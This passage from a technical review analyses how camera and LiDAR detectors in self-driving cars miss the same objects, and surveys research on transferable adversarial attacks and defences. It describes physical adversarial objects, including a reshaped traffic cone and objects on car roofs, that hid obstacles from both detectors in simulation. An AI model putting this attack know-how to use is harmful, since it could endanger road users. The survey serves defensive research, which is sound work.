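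Phi is lower for small objects, but the two detectors miss them together more often. A cone or a pedestrian may return too few laser points for the LiDAR-only detector while the camera image is still sharp enough for the camera-only detector. Cao and colleagues found that this happened most often between 10 and 30 metres. Trucks return plenty of points, so the camera-only detector seldom finds one that the LiDAR-only detector has missed. Judged by correlation alone, the pair is more diverse for pedestrians than for trucks, but a pedestrian is about 1.4 times as likely as a truck to be missed by both.

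### What the camera–LiDAR figures leave uncertain

Some of the camera's misses may be errors of position. A box with the right size and direction that is shifted only along its length fails the overlap limit of 0.3 once the shift is a little over half that length. This is about 2.4 metres for a car 4.5 metres long, but about 38 centimetres for a pedestrian 70 centimetres across. A camera-only detector could detect a pedestrian, place the box half a metre too far away and be counted as missing them. A car that brakes for anything roughly ahead would still stop, so the table may overstate the joint misses that matter for safety.

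Cao and colleagues repeated their analysis with overlap thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 and confidence thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4. Their decision rules stayed largely the same. This result provides little evidence about phi, which can still change with the threshold.

They also replaced StreamPETR, which had a mean average precision of 55.0%, with two weaker camera-only detectors, the weakest at 29.8%. With stronger camera-only detectors, the pair found more objects together and missed fewer together. The share of objects that only the camera-only detector found rose from 6.4% to 13.7% for pedestrians and from 2.6% to 5.3% for cars. This share was always higher for pedestrians than for cars, including on KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset. The ordering of the classes therefore looks more reliable than any single percentage, which would be different with today's best detectors.

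The effect of shared training data is harder to separate from the effect of difficult scenes, because camera-only and LiDAR-only detectors for nuScenes generally train on the same scenes. If those scenes contain few bicycles at night, both detectors may handle them badly even if both sensors record them clearly. Gottschalk and colleagues could separate the two causes because they trained their own networks on separate images. An equivalent test for sensors would be to train the camera-only detector on one set of streets and the LiDAR-only detector on another, then compare their shared misses with those of a pair trained on the same streets.

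The 187,544 labels also come from only 6,019 frames in 150 scenes, so a single car that stays in view could account for 40 labels. The percentages are probably sound for these scenes but may differ in other cities or with other sensors.

### Weather, timing and other common causes

Cao and colleagues left weather and lighting out of their analysis because nuScenes describes these for whole scenes, not for individual objects. Both can affect two sensors at once, though often unequally. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, LiDAR and radar faults by origin. Glare and low sun mainly degrade camera images. Fog reduces image contrast and also scatters and weakens laser pulses, so the point cloud is sparser and has a shorter range. Rain and snow also affect both sensors. Dirt or ice can cover a camera lens and a LiDAR window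 during the same journey. Poor visibility affects radar much less.

A rare condition can cause most of the joint misses even if it barely changes either detector's average miss rate. Suppose each detector misses 1 object in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 20 in fog, fog covers 2% of driving, and the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Overall, each detector misses about 2 objects in 1,000. If the misses were independent throughout, both detectors would miss the same object about 4 times in a million, but they actually do so 51 times, although the correlation between their misses (phi) is only 0.02. Fog accounts for 98% of these joint misses, so a test drive without fog would greatly underestimate their rate.

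Experiments have mostly tested faults one at a time. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) blocked 90% of the LiDAR data in a fusion model but left the camera images clean, a favourable case because one sensor still worked. The fusion model found objects that the LiDAR-only version missed. Possenti and colleagues note that earlier fault-simulation tools gave only marginal attention to simultaneous faults. Their toolkit has 94 routines for degrading camera, LiDAR and radar data, and other researchers could use it to fill in two-by-two tables for fog or dirt.

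Timing is a less visible cause of shared errors. A spinning LiDAR records different directions at different moments, and a camera takes its picture at yet another moment. At 15 metres per second, an object moves 75 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a driving dataset recorded by cooperating vehicles, compares ways to match the two sensors. Pairing images and scans by their timestamps gave an average overlap of 0.37. Matching each object separately to the camera frame nearest in time to its laser points raised the average to 0.46, and the share of objects with an overlap above 0.5 from 39% to 59%.

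A delay in one sensor mainly causes errors in that sensor's detector, and the other detector can still be right. A fault in the clock or position estimate that both detectors use could shift every box from both of them. Fusion models combine the two streams before detecting anything, so a delay in one sensor can affect the whole model. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame lowered the mean average precision of 3D detection by up to 88.5%. The researchers caused the delay deliberately, so the result shows how sensitive such models are to delays, not how often delays occur in ordinary driving.

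All the camera–LiDAR counts above come from public research datasets. A commercial fleet drives far more kilometres in far more kinds of weather, with its own sensors and detectors, and its joint miss rate could be higher or lower. That rate is also harder to measure on the road than on a labelled dataset. Engineers can find objects that only one detector reported by looking for disagreements in the vehicle's log. Objects that both detectors missed leave no disagreement in the log, so finding them requires another source, such as a later frame, a human reviewer or a third sensor.

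## Attacks carried from one model to another of the same sensor type

Attackers without access to a car's detector can build an attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the detector. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2014 that changes built to fool one image classifier often fooled others, even ones with a different architecture or different training data (recounted in Wiedeman and Wang, 2021, *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*). In a later study, researchers sent inputs to a private model, trained a substitute on its outputs, and used attacks built on the substitute against the original (described in Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*). This worked on machine-learning services from Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

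Liu and colleagues also report that an attack meant to cause any wrong answer transfers better than one meant to cause a particular wrong answer, and that two fooled classifiers often give different wrong labels. Such disagreement can help a majority vote between classifiers, but it doesn't help when two detectors both miss a pedestrian, because neither outputs anything at that spot.

### Reading a transfer matrix

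Most transfer experiments follow the same design. Researchers train several models, build attacks on one of them (the source) with full access to it, and run the altered inputs through the others (the targets). They repeat this with each model as the source and record the results in a transfer matrix, which has a row for each source and a column for each target.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, published several such matrices for classifiers that take the points of a single object and name its class. PointNet processes points individually, PointNet++ works up from small groups of points, DGCNN connects neighbouring points in a graph, and PointConv applies a form of convolution. The test objects came from 16 categories of synthetic shapes, each reduced to 1,024 points, and the attack could move a point by at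 most 0.18 along each axis. Researchers usually scale such shapes to a radius of about 1, so the limit is roughly 9% of an object's length. The attack, MAT-Adv, gave this matrix:

| Attack built on | PointNet fails | PointNet++ fails | DGCNN fails | PointConv fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 81% | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| PointNet++ | 20% | 99% | 25% | 20% |
| DGCNN | 21% | 26% | 99% | 24% |
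| PointConv | 13% | 13% | 20% | 91% |

In the first row, attacks built on PointNet made it misclassify 81% of the shapes it had originally classified correctly. The other three classifiers misclassified 30%, 29% and 20% of the same altered shapes. Attacks built on PointNet++, in the second row, succeeded 99% of the time on PointNet++ and 20% to 25% of the time on the others. Attacks built on DGCNN transferred about as well, at 21% to 26%. Attacks built on PointConv transferred least well, at 13%, 13% and 20%.

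Each column shows how often attacks built on the other models fooled one model. PointNet was the hardest to fool this way (20%, 21% and 13%) and DGCNN the easiest (29%, 25% and 20%). The matrix is not symmetric, since attacks built on PointNet fooled PointNet++ 30% of the time, while attacks built on PointNet++ fooled PointNet 20% of the time.

Each cell gives one model's failure rate, so the matrix doesn't show how often two models failed on the same shape. For attacks built on PointNet, PointNet failed on 81% of the altered shapes and PointNet++ on 30%. Both therefore failed on between 11% and 30% of the shapes. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 24%. The strict transfer rate, which counts only attacks that succeeded on PointNet, could be anywhere from 13% to 37%. These calculations treat both percentages as shares of the same shapes, which is nearly true because the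 classifiers were about 99% accurate on unaltered ones. The joint failure rate can be determined exactly only if the attack always fools its source model, because every failure of the second model is then shared.

### Attacks that work only on their source

3D-Adv, a 2019 method and the first to produce adversarial point clouds, always fooled its source in these tests. On the other classifiers it succeeded between 0.7% and 2.7% of the time, which is about how often they made mistakes on unaltered shapes. Averaging the cells on the diagonal, and separately the twelve off it, gives this comparison with three attacks designed to transfer:

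| Attack | On its source, limit 0.18 | On other classifiers, limit 0.18 | On other classifiers, limit 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 100% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| AdvPC | 99% | 16% | 22% |
| PF-Attack | 69% | 12% | 28% |
| MAT-Adv | 92% | 22% | 47% |

A larger limit did not improve the transfer of 3D-Adv but more than doubled that of PF-Attack and MAT-Adv. MAT-Adv describes a shape as a set of spheres that fill it and changes the spheres, so neighbouring points move together. It did not always transfer best, since attacks built on PointConv fooled PointNet++ 22% of the time with AdvPC and 13% with MAT-Adv.

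The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a set of ten furniture and household categories, with the limit at 0.45, MAT-Adv attacks fooled the other three classifiers 73% to 84% of the time when built on DGCNN and 36% to 56% when built on PointConv. On a dataset of real scans with background clutter and missing parts, even attacks limited to 0.18 and built on PointNet fooled the others 45% to 51% of the time. Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers, which perform worse on such scans and are therefore easier to fool.

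A newer architecture didn't reliably protect the target. At the 0.18 limit, attacks built on DGCNN fooled three newer classifiers 16% to 22% of the time and a fourth, Mamba3D, 60% of the time. Mamba3D was also the easiest of the four to fool with every other attack tested.

### Attacks on what the classifiers have in common

Two later papers improved transfer by targeting features that different classifiers share. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) mapped which points mattered most in each of several classifiers and found that the maps overlapped heavily. For an aeroplane, for example, the nose, wings and tail mattered most. Their attack, CFG, concentrates on disrupting the features a source network draws from the most important parts.

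CFG fooled other classifiers 53% of the time on average with the limit at 0.18 and 64% with the limit at 0.45, while PF-Attack reached 40% at 0.18. Removing the term that directs the attack to the shared features cut CFG's success from about 80% to about 15% on PointNet++ and from 39% to 2% on DGCNN, though it still always fooled its source. This is fairly direct evidence that the attack exploits the classifiers' reliance on the same parts of an object. CFG worked best on features from an early-middle layer of the source. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first layer does not yet capture what matters, while later layers are too specific to the source.

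The choice of target mattered more than the choice of source. Averaged over sources, CFG fooled PointNet 22% of the time, DGCNN 34%, and two variants of PointNet++ 76% and 81%. Averaged over targets, success rates ranged only from 39% to 64% across sources. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect a fragile target more than similarity between the two models.

The same paper lists 3D-Adv as transferring 6% to 31% of the time, far above the 1% in the MAT-Adv experiments. Pang and colleagues took the higher figures from the earlier PF-Attack paper. In their own tests on six newer classifiers, 3D-Adv succeeded less than 2% of the time. The datasets also differ, and the counting rules may too. The MAT-Adv paper counts only shapes classified correctly before the attack. Pang and colleagues define success as the share of altered shapes that the target misclassifies, which could include shapes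 it would have misclassified anyway. Transfer rates from different papers are hard to compare without the failure rates on unaltered inputs.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, from a team that overlaps with the MAT-Adv team, went a step further with an attack called CoSA. It allows only changes that can be built from a few typical shapes of the object's class. They tested it on PointNet, DGCNN, the transformer PCT and PointMamba, which belongs to a newer family of architectures. With a limit of 0.18 on 40 categories of synthetic objects, these were the results on the other models:

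| Attack built on | PointNet fails | DGCNN fails | PCT fails | PointMamba fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 55% | 49% | 63% |
| DGCNN | 40% | – | 46% | 73% |
| PCT | 36% | 59% | – | 74% |
| PointMamba | 39% | 46% | 33% | – |

The average is 51%. Attacks built on PointNet fooled DGCNN only 27% of the time without either restriction on the changes, and 52% of the time with the class-based restriction alone. In the same tests, CFG transferred well from DGCNN and PCT but only 10% to 13% of the time from PointMamba. Each of the three papers reports its own attack as the best overall, but in these comparisons no independent group ran all three under the same conditions.

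The papers give every attack the same limit, but an attack need not use all of it. By one measure of total movement, CoSA changed a shape 25 times as much as 3D-Adv did, and CFG changed it 34 times as much as 3D-Adv. The improvement since 2019 comes partly from larger changes and partly from better-chosen ones.

### Image networks and attacks on several models

Image classifiers can fail completely on attacks built on other networks. Yang and colleagues trained groups of three small networks on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs and averaged the outputs within each group. The attacker had no access to these networks but trained other groups of three, five and eight networks on the same photographs. In a deliberately hard test, the attacker made 30 altered versions of each photograph, and the defending group got credit only if it classified all 30 correctly.

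The group was 93.9% accurate on unaltered photographs. An attacker without access to the group reduced this to 9.6% when each pixel value could change by at most 1% of its range, and to zero when the limit was 3%, or about 8 steps on the usual scale of 255. An attacker with full access reduced accuracy to 1.1% at the 1% limit. The attacker without access did nearly as well, given the same training data and 30 attempts per photograph.

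The attacker used several networks together. Liu and colleagues summarise earlier work in which attacks that fooled several models at once were more likely to fool another, in line with Yao and colleagues' theory. The Eckhardt–Lee reasoning helps explain why. Suppose that half of all altered images each fool 20% of the networks someone might train, and the other half each fool 80%. A randomly chosen altered image has a 50% chance of fooling a new network. If it has already fooled one other network, the chance is 68%, and if it has fooled three, it is 79%, because the image is then very probably from the stronger half. An attacker can therefore improve the odds of fooling a new network just by testing altered images on several substitutes and keeping those that fool all of them.

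In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) consider a company that deploys a classifier and, each time an attacker obtains a copy, replaces it with a new version trained on the same data. The attacker collects every retired version and can build attacks on all of them together. Ding and colleagues call the success of these attacks on the next version compound transferability. They also consider a "highly cautious" attacker who uses only attacks that worked on every earlier version. The same situation could arise with vehicles if a manufacturer updates a detector by retraining it on largely the same recordings and attackers can extract the software from older cars.

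### What classifiers can show about detectors

Transfer rates for classifiers may not match how often an attack hides an object from a second detector, because a detector has to find an object as well as label it. The rates could overstate this because they count any wrong label as a success, while a car can still brake for a van that its detector labels as a truck. They could also understate it because an attack can make a detector miss an object by pushing its confidence just below the threshold, which may take a smaller change than making a classifier prefer another class.

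Most of the shapes in these experiments were complete computer models with 1,024 points spread over the surface, whereas a laser scanner on a car records only the sides that face it and may get only a few points from a distant object. Scaled to a car 4.5 metres long, the 0.18 limit would let a point move about 40 centimetres along each axis, while the nuScenes scanner is accurate to about 2 centimetres. An attacker who alters the recorded data could move points that far, but one who has to build a real object can't move its points freely.

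Transfer was higher on real scans than on synthetic shapes in all three papers. Pang and colleagues and the MAT-Adv paper both attribute this to the difficulty of classifying real scans. If they are right, LiDAR-only detectors might share more failures on sparse, distant objects than on close ones, where an attack would have to overcome stronger evidence. The effect of distance on ordinary misses makes this plausible, but it is inferred from results on classifiers.

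Researchers could answer the question more directly with a transfer matrix whose rows and columns are detectors that read the same sensor. Each cell would give the share of objects the target detector found before the attack and missed afterwards. The researchers would have to use one matching rule throughout, report near and far objects separately, and record for each object whether the source and the target both missed it.

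### Training networks to resist each other's attacks

Developers can try to train networks so that the same attacks don't fool all of them. Yang and colleagues' DVERGE method trains each network in a group to resist the altered images made for the others. In a group of three, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another. With an earlier method that encourages networks to differ in how they spread probability across incorrect classes, 60% to 70% transferred. With another that makes their gradients less aligned, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks.

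Transfer between pairs was harder to keep low in larger groups. When Yang and colleagues trained five networks with the strongest alterations, most pairs became less alike, but 79% of attacks on the second network also fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. They did not explain this exception, which an average over all pairs could easily have hidden.

To find out whether the protection survives a better-informed attacker, they varied what the attacker knew. The figures below are the accuracy of a three-network group when pixels could change by up to 3% of their range:

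| Training | Unaltered photographs | Attack built on ordinary networks | Attack built on networks trained the same way | Attack with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | not reported | 48.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | not reported | 44.1% |

DVERGE lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three percentage points and blocked about half of the transferred attacks. But more than half of that gain disappeared when the attacker trained substitutes by the same method, and nearly all of it when the attacker had the networks themselves. Eight networks did somewhat better than three, scoring 65.0%, 32.0% and 10.7% against the three attacks, in that order.

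The last column is consistent with transfer rates of 3% to 6% because the two measure different things. The transfer rates are for attacks built on one network and tried on another, while the last column is for an attacker with full access, who builds each attack against the whole group. DVERGE spreads out the networks' weaknesses but does not remove them, so an input that defeats the group can still exist even when an attack built on one member rarely defeats it. The group also averages its members' outputs, so the attack only has to make the average wrong. A pair of detectors would be harder to defeat in a car that brakes when either one reports an obstacle.

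Adversarial training, in which each training step includes attacks on the network, makes individual networks harder to fool. It held up far better against an attacker with full access but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 17 percentage points. Combining it with DVERGE recovered about four of those points. On the same processor, training three networks took 1 hour with ordinary training, 10.5 hours with DVERGE and 11.5 hours with adversarial training.

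The CoSA paper tested adversarial training for point clouds. At the 0.18 limit, attacks built on an ordinary PointNet fooled adversarially trained versions of the other three classifiers 20% to 30% of the time, compared with 49% to 63% for ordinary versions. Removing or repairing suspicious points before classification also helped. In the MAT-Adv tests, at the 0.45 limit, the strongest such method cut transfer from PointNet from 41–54% to 11–13%. These attacks were built on an undefended model, so the figures correspond to the second column of results in the table above, where DVERGE also looked strongest.

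### Separating what two networks compute

Wiedeman and Wang trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits and varied how far apart the two networks' weights were. The distance did not affect how well attacks transferred between them. Networks with very different weights were doing nearly the same calculation. The features from a later layer of one network were close to a linear transformation of the other's, for both altered and unaltered images.

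They next added a training penalty for this correlation between features. Attack transfer fell considerably, and accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changed, but the reduction in transfer shrank as the attacks were allowed larger changes. Pairs trained with the penalty and then with DVERGE had lower transfer than pairs trained with DVERGE alone.

In another of their experiments, they built a network that splits midway into two paths, each producing its own reconstruction of the image, and applied the penalty to the features in the two paths. They counted an image as handled correctly if a classifier got the right answer from at least one reconstruction, which resembles a car that brakes when either detector reports an obstacle. Although the attacks targeted both paths at once, the split network protected more images than a conventional single-path network. Accuracy fell for both networks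 as the attacks grew stronger. Protection improved steadily as the paths shared fewer layers, and was greatest when they shared none. The images were digits and small photographs, but the result suggests that processing shared by two detectors, such as a common early stage, can give an attacker a single target.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, trained groups of networks with a penalty that spreads their gradient directions apart and balances the gradients' sizes. Without the balancing, an attacker can concentrate on the network most sensitive to small changes. On CIFAR-10, a group of three trained this way was 84.4% accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary group. Under an iterative attack limited to 1% of the pixel range, it was 64.7% accurate, compared with 56.6% for the ordinary group.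 Luo and colleagues report that attacks transferred poorly between the members.

The 56.6% for Luo and colleagues' ordinary group calls for caution, because Yang and colleagues' ordinary group fell to 1.1% under an attack with full access and the same 1% limit. Luo and colleagues also trained on noisy copies of the photographs, which may have made their networks somewhat harder to fool. But each step of their attack was as large as the whole permitted change, while Yang and colleagues used smaller steps and several starting points, which usually finds more mistakes. Wiedeman and Wang note that many earlier defences stopped weak attacks by making the gradient hard to follow and then failed against stronger ones. An eight-point gain against a weak attack does not rule out the same problem here.

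### Replacing a model after a leak

Methods that train a whole group together don't suit a company that has to replace a leaked model, because it doesn't know in advance how many versions it will need. A simpler option is to change only the starting values or the order of the training examples, but Ding and colleagues expect the resulting versions to remain vulnerable to the same attacks, since networks trained on the same data tend to reach similar solutions. They also see no principled reason why a different architecture should reduce transfer, and there are often few high-performing architectures for a given task. Gottschalk and colleagues' results for ordinary errors are consistent with these expectations.

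Ding and colleagues' method changes the training data without collecting more real examples. For each version, the developer adds synthetic images, unrelated to the task, to the training examples of each class. The network learns to use the features of these images too, and because each version gets a different set, each has different weaknesses. An earlier method chose the sets at random. Ding and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that choosing them carefully greatly reduces compound transferability, and they developed a search procedure that takes the earlier versions into account when choosing each new set.

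They tested the procedure on classifiers for everyday objects, medical images and faces, with between 7 and 1,283 classes, and report much greater resistance than with the random choice or with methods that train networks to be dissimilar. Their threat model gives the attacker every retired version but no access to the current one, so the procedure defends against transfer only until the current version leaks too. It also assumes that the company notices each leak, since a manufacturer that didn't know a detector's software had been copied would have no reason to replace it.

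## One physical object presented to camera and LiDAR

In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues reshaped a traffic cone so that a camera detector and a separate LiDAR detector both missed it in all 100 test scenes. Other researchers have mostly attacked single models that combine the two sensors, so it is harder to tell how often separate detectors would fail together.

### How one object affects two sensors

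Changing an object's shape, for example by denting it, moves the LiDAR points and alters the outline and shading that the camera records. Changing its colours may add to the effect on the camera.

Published attacks of this kind generally start from a 3D computer model of an ordinary object and simulate the camera image and LiDAR point cloud it would produce in a real driving scene. A program then repeatedly makes small changes to the model that lower the detectors' confidence that an object is present. Limits on the size and smoothness of the changes keep the object plausible.

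The attacks differ in how many scenes one object is meant to work in. Yulong Cao and colleagues fitted a shape to each scene, assuming that the attacker had recorded the road in advance. Other teams built universal objects, each designed for a whole dataset. A universal object has to work against many backgrounds and will usually succeed less often, but the attacker doesn't need to know the scene beforehand.

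### The systems that researchers attacked

Some driving systems run a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately and merge their object lists by fixed rules. In a cascaded model, an image detector picks out regions, and a second network searches for objects among the LiDAR points in those regions.

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, attacked a cascaded model by placing an object on the roofs of cars. The same researchers also attacked a fusion model in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021). Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, used a rooftop object to attack a different fusion model. *AdvMTO* describes using a traffic cone to attack three newer detectors. In each study's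 main experiments, the attacker had full access to the model or pair of models under attack.

| Study | What the researchers attacked | Where they tested it | Did they count objects that both detectors missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yulong Cao and colleagues | Four pairs of separate camera and LiDAR detectors | Simulation, with small physical tests | Yes |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues, first paper | One cascaded model | Simulation | No |
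| Abdelfattah and colleagues, second paper | One cascaded model and one fusion model | Simulation | No |
| Tu and colleagues | One fusion model | Simulation | No |
| *AdvMTO* | Two fusion models and one camera-only detector | Simulation | No |

### Two separate detectors that miss the same object

Autoware.AI and Baidu's Apollo are open-source driving systems that merge the outputs of separate camera and LiDAR networks. Yulong Cao and colleagues used the LiDAR detectors from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, the camera detector from Apollo 5.5, and YOLO v3, a public image detector included in Autoware.AI. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors in a pair missed the object, because no fusion rule could then recover it. The published success rate is therefore a joint miss rate for two separate detectors, even though the driving systems fuse the two sensors.

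For each type of object they chose 100 real scenes from KITTI in which the pairs detected the unaltered object. They then inserted the altered object digitally, seven metres ahead of the car, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. Both detectors missed it at these rates:

| LiDAR detector | Camera detector | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 91% |
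| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 97% |

The pairs that include YOLO v3 combine detectors from different developers, but they did no better against the attack than the all-Apollo pairs. With 100 scenes, the difference between 91% and 93% is too small to be meaningful, and there is no sign that using a second developer's detector protected the pair.

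The baseline was less strict than the success criterion, because an unaltered object counted as detected if either detector found it. In some scenes one detector may already have missed the ordinary cone, in which case the attack had to defeat only the other.

A joint miss rate this high gives almost no information about correlation. If both detectors missed the toy car in 91 of 100 scenes, they may both have found it in the other nine, which would make phi equal to 1. Or only one of them may have found it in each of those nine scenes, which could make phi about −0.05. The coincidence ratio would be between 1.0 and 1.1 in either case. Both detectors missed the cone and the bench every time, so phi is undefined for those objects.

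The result also does not prove that the detectors share a weakness. The program lowered both detectors' confidence at once, so a successful shape may combine one change that defeats the camera detector with an unrelated change that defeats the LiDAR detector. Building a shape against only one detector and then testing it on the other would distinguish between these explanations.

When the researchers moved the cone's surface at random, by about the same average distance as in the attack (3.3 centimetres), both detectors missed it in only 8% of scenes. A trial-and-error search that didn't use the networks' gradients reached 9% after 2,000 attempts per scene. Cones that defeat both detectors are thus uncommon among similarly damaged cones, but a search with full access to the networks found one for every scene. Halving the permitted change lowered the success rate from 100% to 93%, and halving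 it again lowered the rate to 76%.

Yulong Cao and colleagues also tested toy cars built for one pair on the other pairs and report an average success rate of about 75%. But the four pairs contain only four different detectors, so eight of the 12 possible transfers between pairs keep one detector to which the attacker already has full access. The average therefore mixes these partial transfers with transfers to an entirely new pair, which are probably harder.

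### From simulation to printed objects

The physical evidence for this attack is much thinner than the simulated evidence. On a real road, Yulong Cao and colleagues drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR around an altered 3D-printed cube 75 centimetres across. Apollo 2.5's LiDAR detector found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube of the same size. This test didn't include a camera, and the team later lost access to the car.

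The researchers then built a laboratory version at a scale of 1 to 6.67, with a printed cone on a paper road, a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. At least one Apollo 5.5 detector found an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both missed the altered cone at 18. When the researchers replaced the LiDAR detector with the older version, both detectors missed the same altered cone at 17 positions. The camera detector was the same in both tests, so the second tested transfer only to a different LiDAR detector.

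With 18 successes in only 20 positions, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. The positions were also close together, within an area the size of a 40-centimetre square about three metres from a full-sized car. The researchers chose that area because the detectors found the ordinary cone most reliably there.

In a driving simulator, Apollo drove towards the altered cone 100 times at 30 kilometres an hour and hit it every time. It stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 comparison runs. According to the log, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame. This matters because a moving car gets many chances to see an obstacle, and one detection in time may be enough. The 100 runs with the altered cone all used the same cone, road and pair of detectors, so they don't establish how often the attack would succeed with other cones.

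### Protecting one detector of the pair

The attack succeeds only if both detectors miss the object, so making one of them more robust can lower the joint miss rate. Yulong Cao and colleagues retrained YOLO v3 with attacked images and left the LiDAR detector unchanged. The joint miss rate for the bench fell to 69%, and the pair still found every ordinary bench. Smoothing the sensor data before detection reduced the rate for the cone to 66%, also without harming ordinary detection. The researchers note that attackers can get around this kind of smoothing by allowing for it when they build the object, but the study didn't test that case. In *Poster*, a later summary of the work, Cao, Wang and colleagues reported that they had informed 31 companies by January 2022 and that 18 had replied and begun to investigate.

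The researchers also suggested adding cameras and LiDARs at different positions, since an object would then have to escape detection from several angles at once. They thought radar might help too, but not as a complete defence, because an object's shape also affects its radar returns and radar detectors are neural networks as well. *AdvMTO* cites a later attack on a fusion of camera, LiDAR and radar, described in a 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Malicious attacks against multi-sensor fusion in autonomous driving*, so a third sensor can't be assumed to be safe from attack.

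### An object on the roof of a car

Hiding a car with a rooftop object differs from hiding a cone because most of the car stays unchanged and both sensors still record it. Abdelfattah and colleagues attacked F-PointNet, a cascaded model. Its first stage, YOLO v3, draws boxes around cars in the image. The second stage uses only the laser points in the direction of each box and places a 3D box among them.

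The researchers measured average precision on KITTI, where a detected box had to overlap the true one by 0.7 when seen from above. These are the results for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Attack | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 83.62 |
| Altered shape, in the LiDAR data only | 37.79 |
| Altered colours, in the image only | 35.98 |
| Altered shape and colours, in both | 22.67 |

The optimised shape doesn't account for all of the drop to 37.79. As a control in their second paper, Abdelfattah and colleagues put a plain grey sphere on every car, and average precision fell from 85.08 to 51.46, which is 34 of the 47 points lost to the shape attack. They attribute this to training, because the second stage was trained only on regions closely surrounding a car, with nothing on the roof. F-PointNet also assumes that every region contains a car, and it still found many cars when the researchers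 accepted looser boxes. Some of its failures are therefore badly placed boxes that might still make a car brake.

The second Abdelfattah paper, which tested the fusion model EPNet, also reports the share of previously detected cars that the model lost under attack. Tu and colleagues used the same measure and the same overlap threshold of 0.7 for their fusion model, MMF. They tested it on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset recorded in North American cities.

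| What the attack targeted | F-PointNet, KITTI | EPNet, KITTI | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unoptimised object) | 24% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| LiDAR | 34% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Camera | 43% | 49% | 26% | 43% |
| Both | 56% | 63% | 33% | 43% |

Attacks on the image made both fusion models miss far more cars than attacks on the LiDAR data did. On XENITH, adding the LiDAR attack to the image attack made almost no difference. Both teams conclude that the networks' image features are easier to corrupt than their LiDAR features. An object that defeats a fusion model through the image may have no effect on a separate LiDAR detector.

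Tu and colleagues report that an object built specifically to fool a LiDAR-only detector hid 32% of the cars the detector had found on KITTI and 24% on XENITH. If a vehicle ran that detector beside a camera-only one and braked when either reported a car, the pair could not miss more cars than the LiDAR-only detector alone. An object of this kind would therefore hide at most about 32% or 24% of those cars from the pair, assuming no other rooftop object fools the LiDAR-only detector more often. On XENITH, that limit is well below the 43% of cars that the fusion model lost.

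### Estimating the overlap in the cascaded model

The F-PointNet results allow a rough estimate of how often both stages fail on the same car. The second stage searches only where the first one points, so a car goes undetected if either stage fails. The combined attack hid 55.6% of cars, which is approximately the share for which at least one stage failed. The image attack alone hid 42.8% and the LiDAR attack alone 34.2%. Adding these and subtracting 55.6% gives an estimated 21.4% of cars for which both stages failed.

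If the failures were independent, both stages would have failed for 14.7% of cars. The coincidence ratio is about 1.5 and phi is about 0.29. Cao and colleagues' unattacked nuScenes pair had similar values, with a ratio of 1.5 and a phi of 0.40.

This arithmetic assumes that each stage fails on the same cars in the combined attack as when attacked alone. If the combination caused extra failures, the true overlap would be larger than 21.4%. The LiDAR test also used boxes drawn by human annotators instead of boxes from YOLO v3, so the two attacks may not have started from the same set of detected cars. A better estimate would need the results for each car.

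### Universal objects on unseen data

An attacker who knows the model but not the recordings it runs on has a harder task. Tu and colleagues tested this by moving objects between KITTI and XENITH, which differ in cameras and LiDAR hardware. An object built on KITTI hid 14% of cars on XENITH, compared with 43% for one built on XENITH. An object built on XENITH hid 13% of cars on KITTI, compared with 33% for one built on KITTI. Unoptimised objects hid 5% to 6%, so some of the effect transferred, but not most. The test changed the data and sensors but kept the same type of model, so it doesn't measure transfer to a different fusion design.

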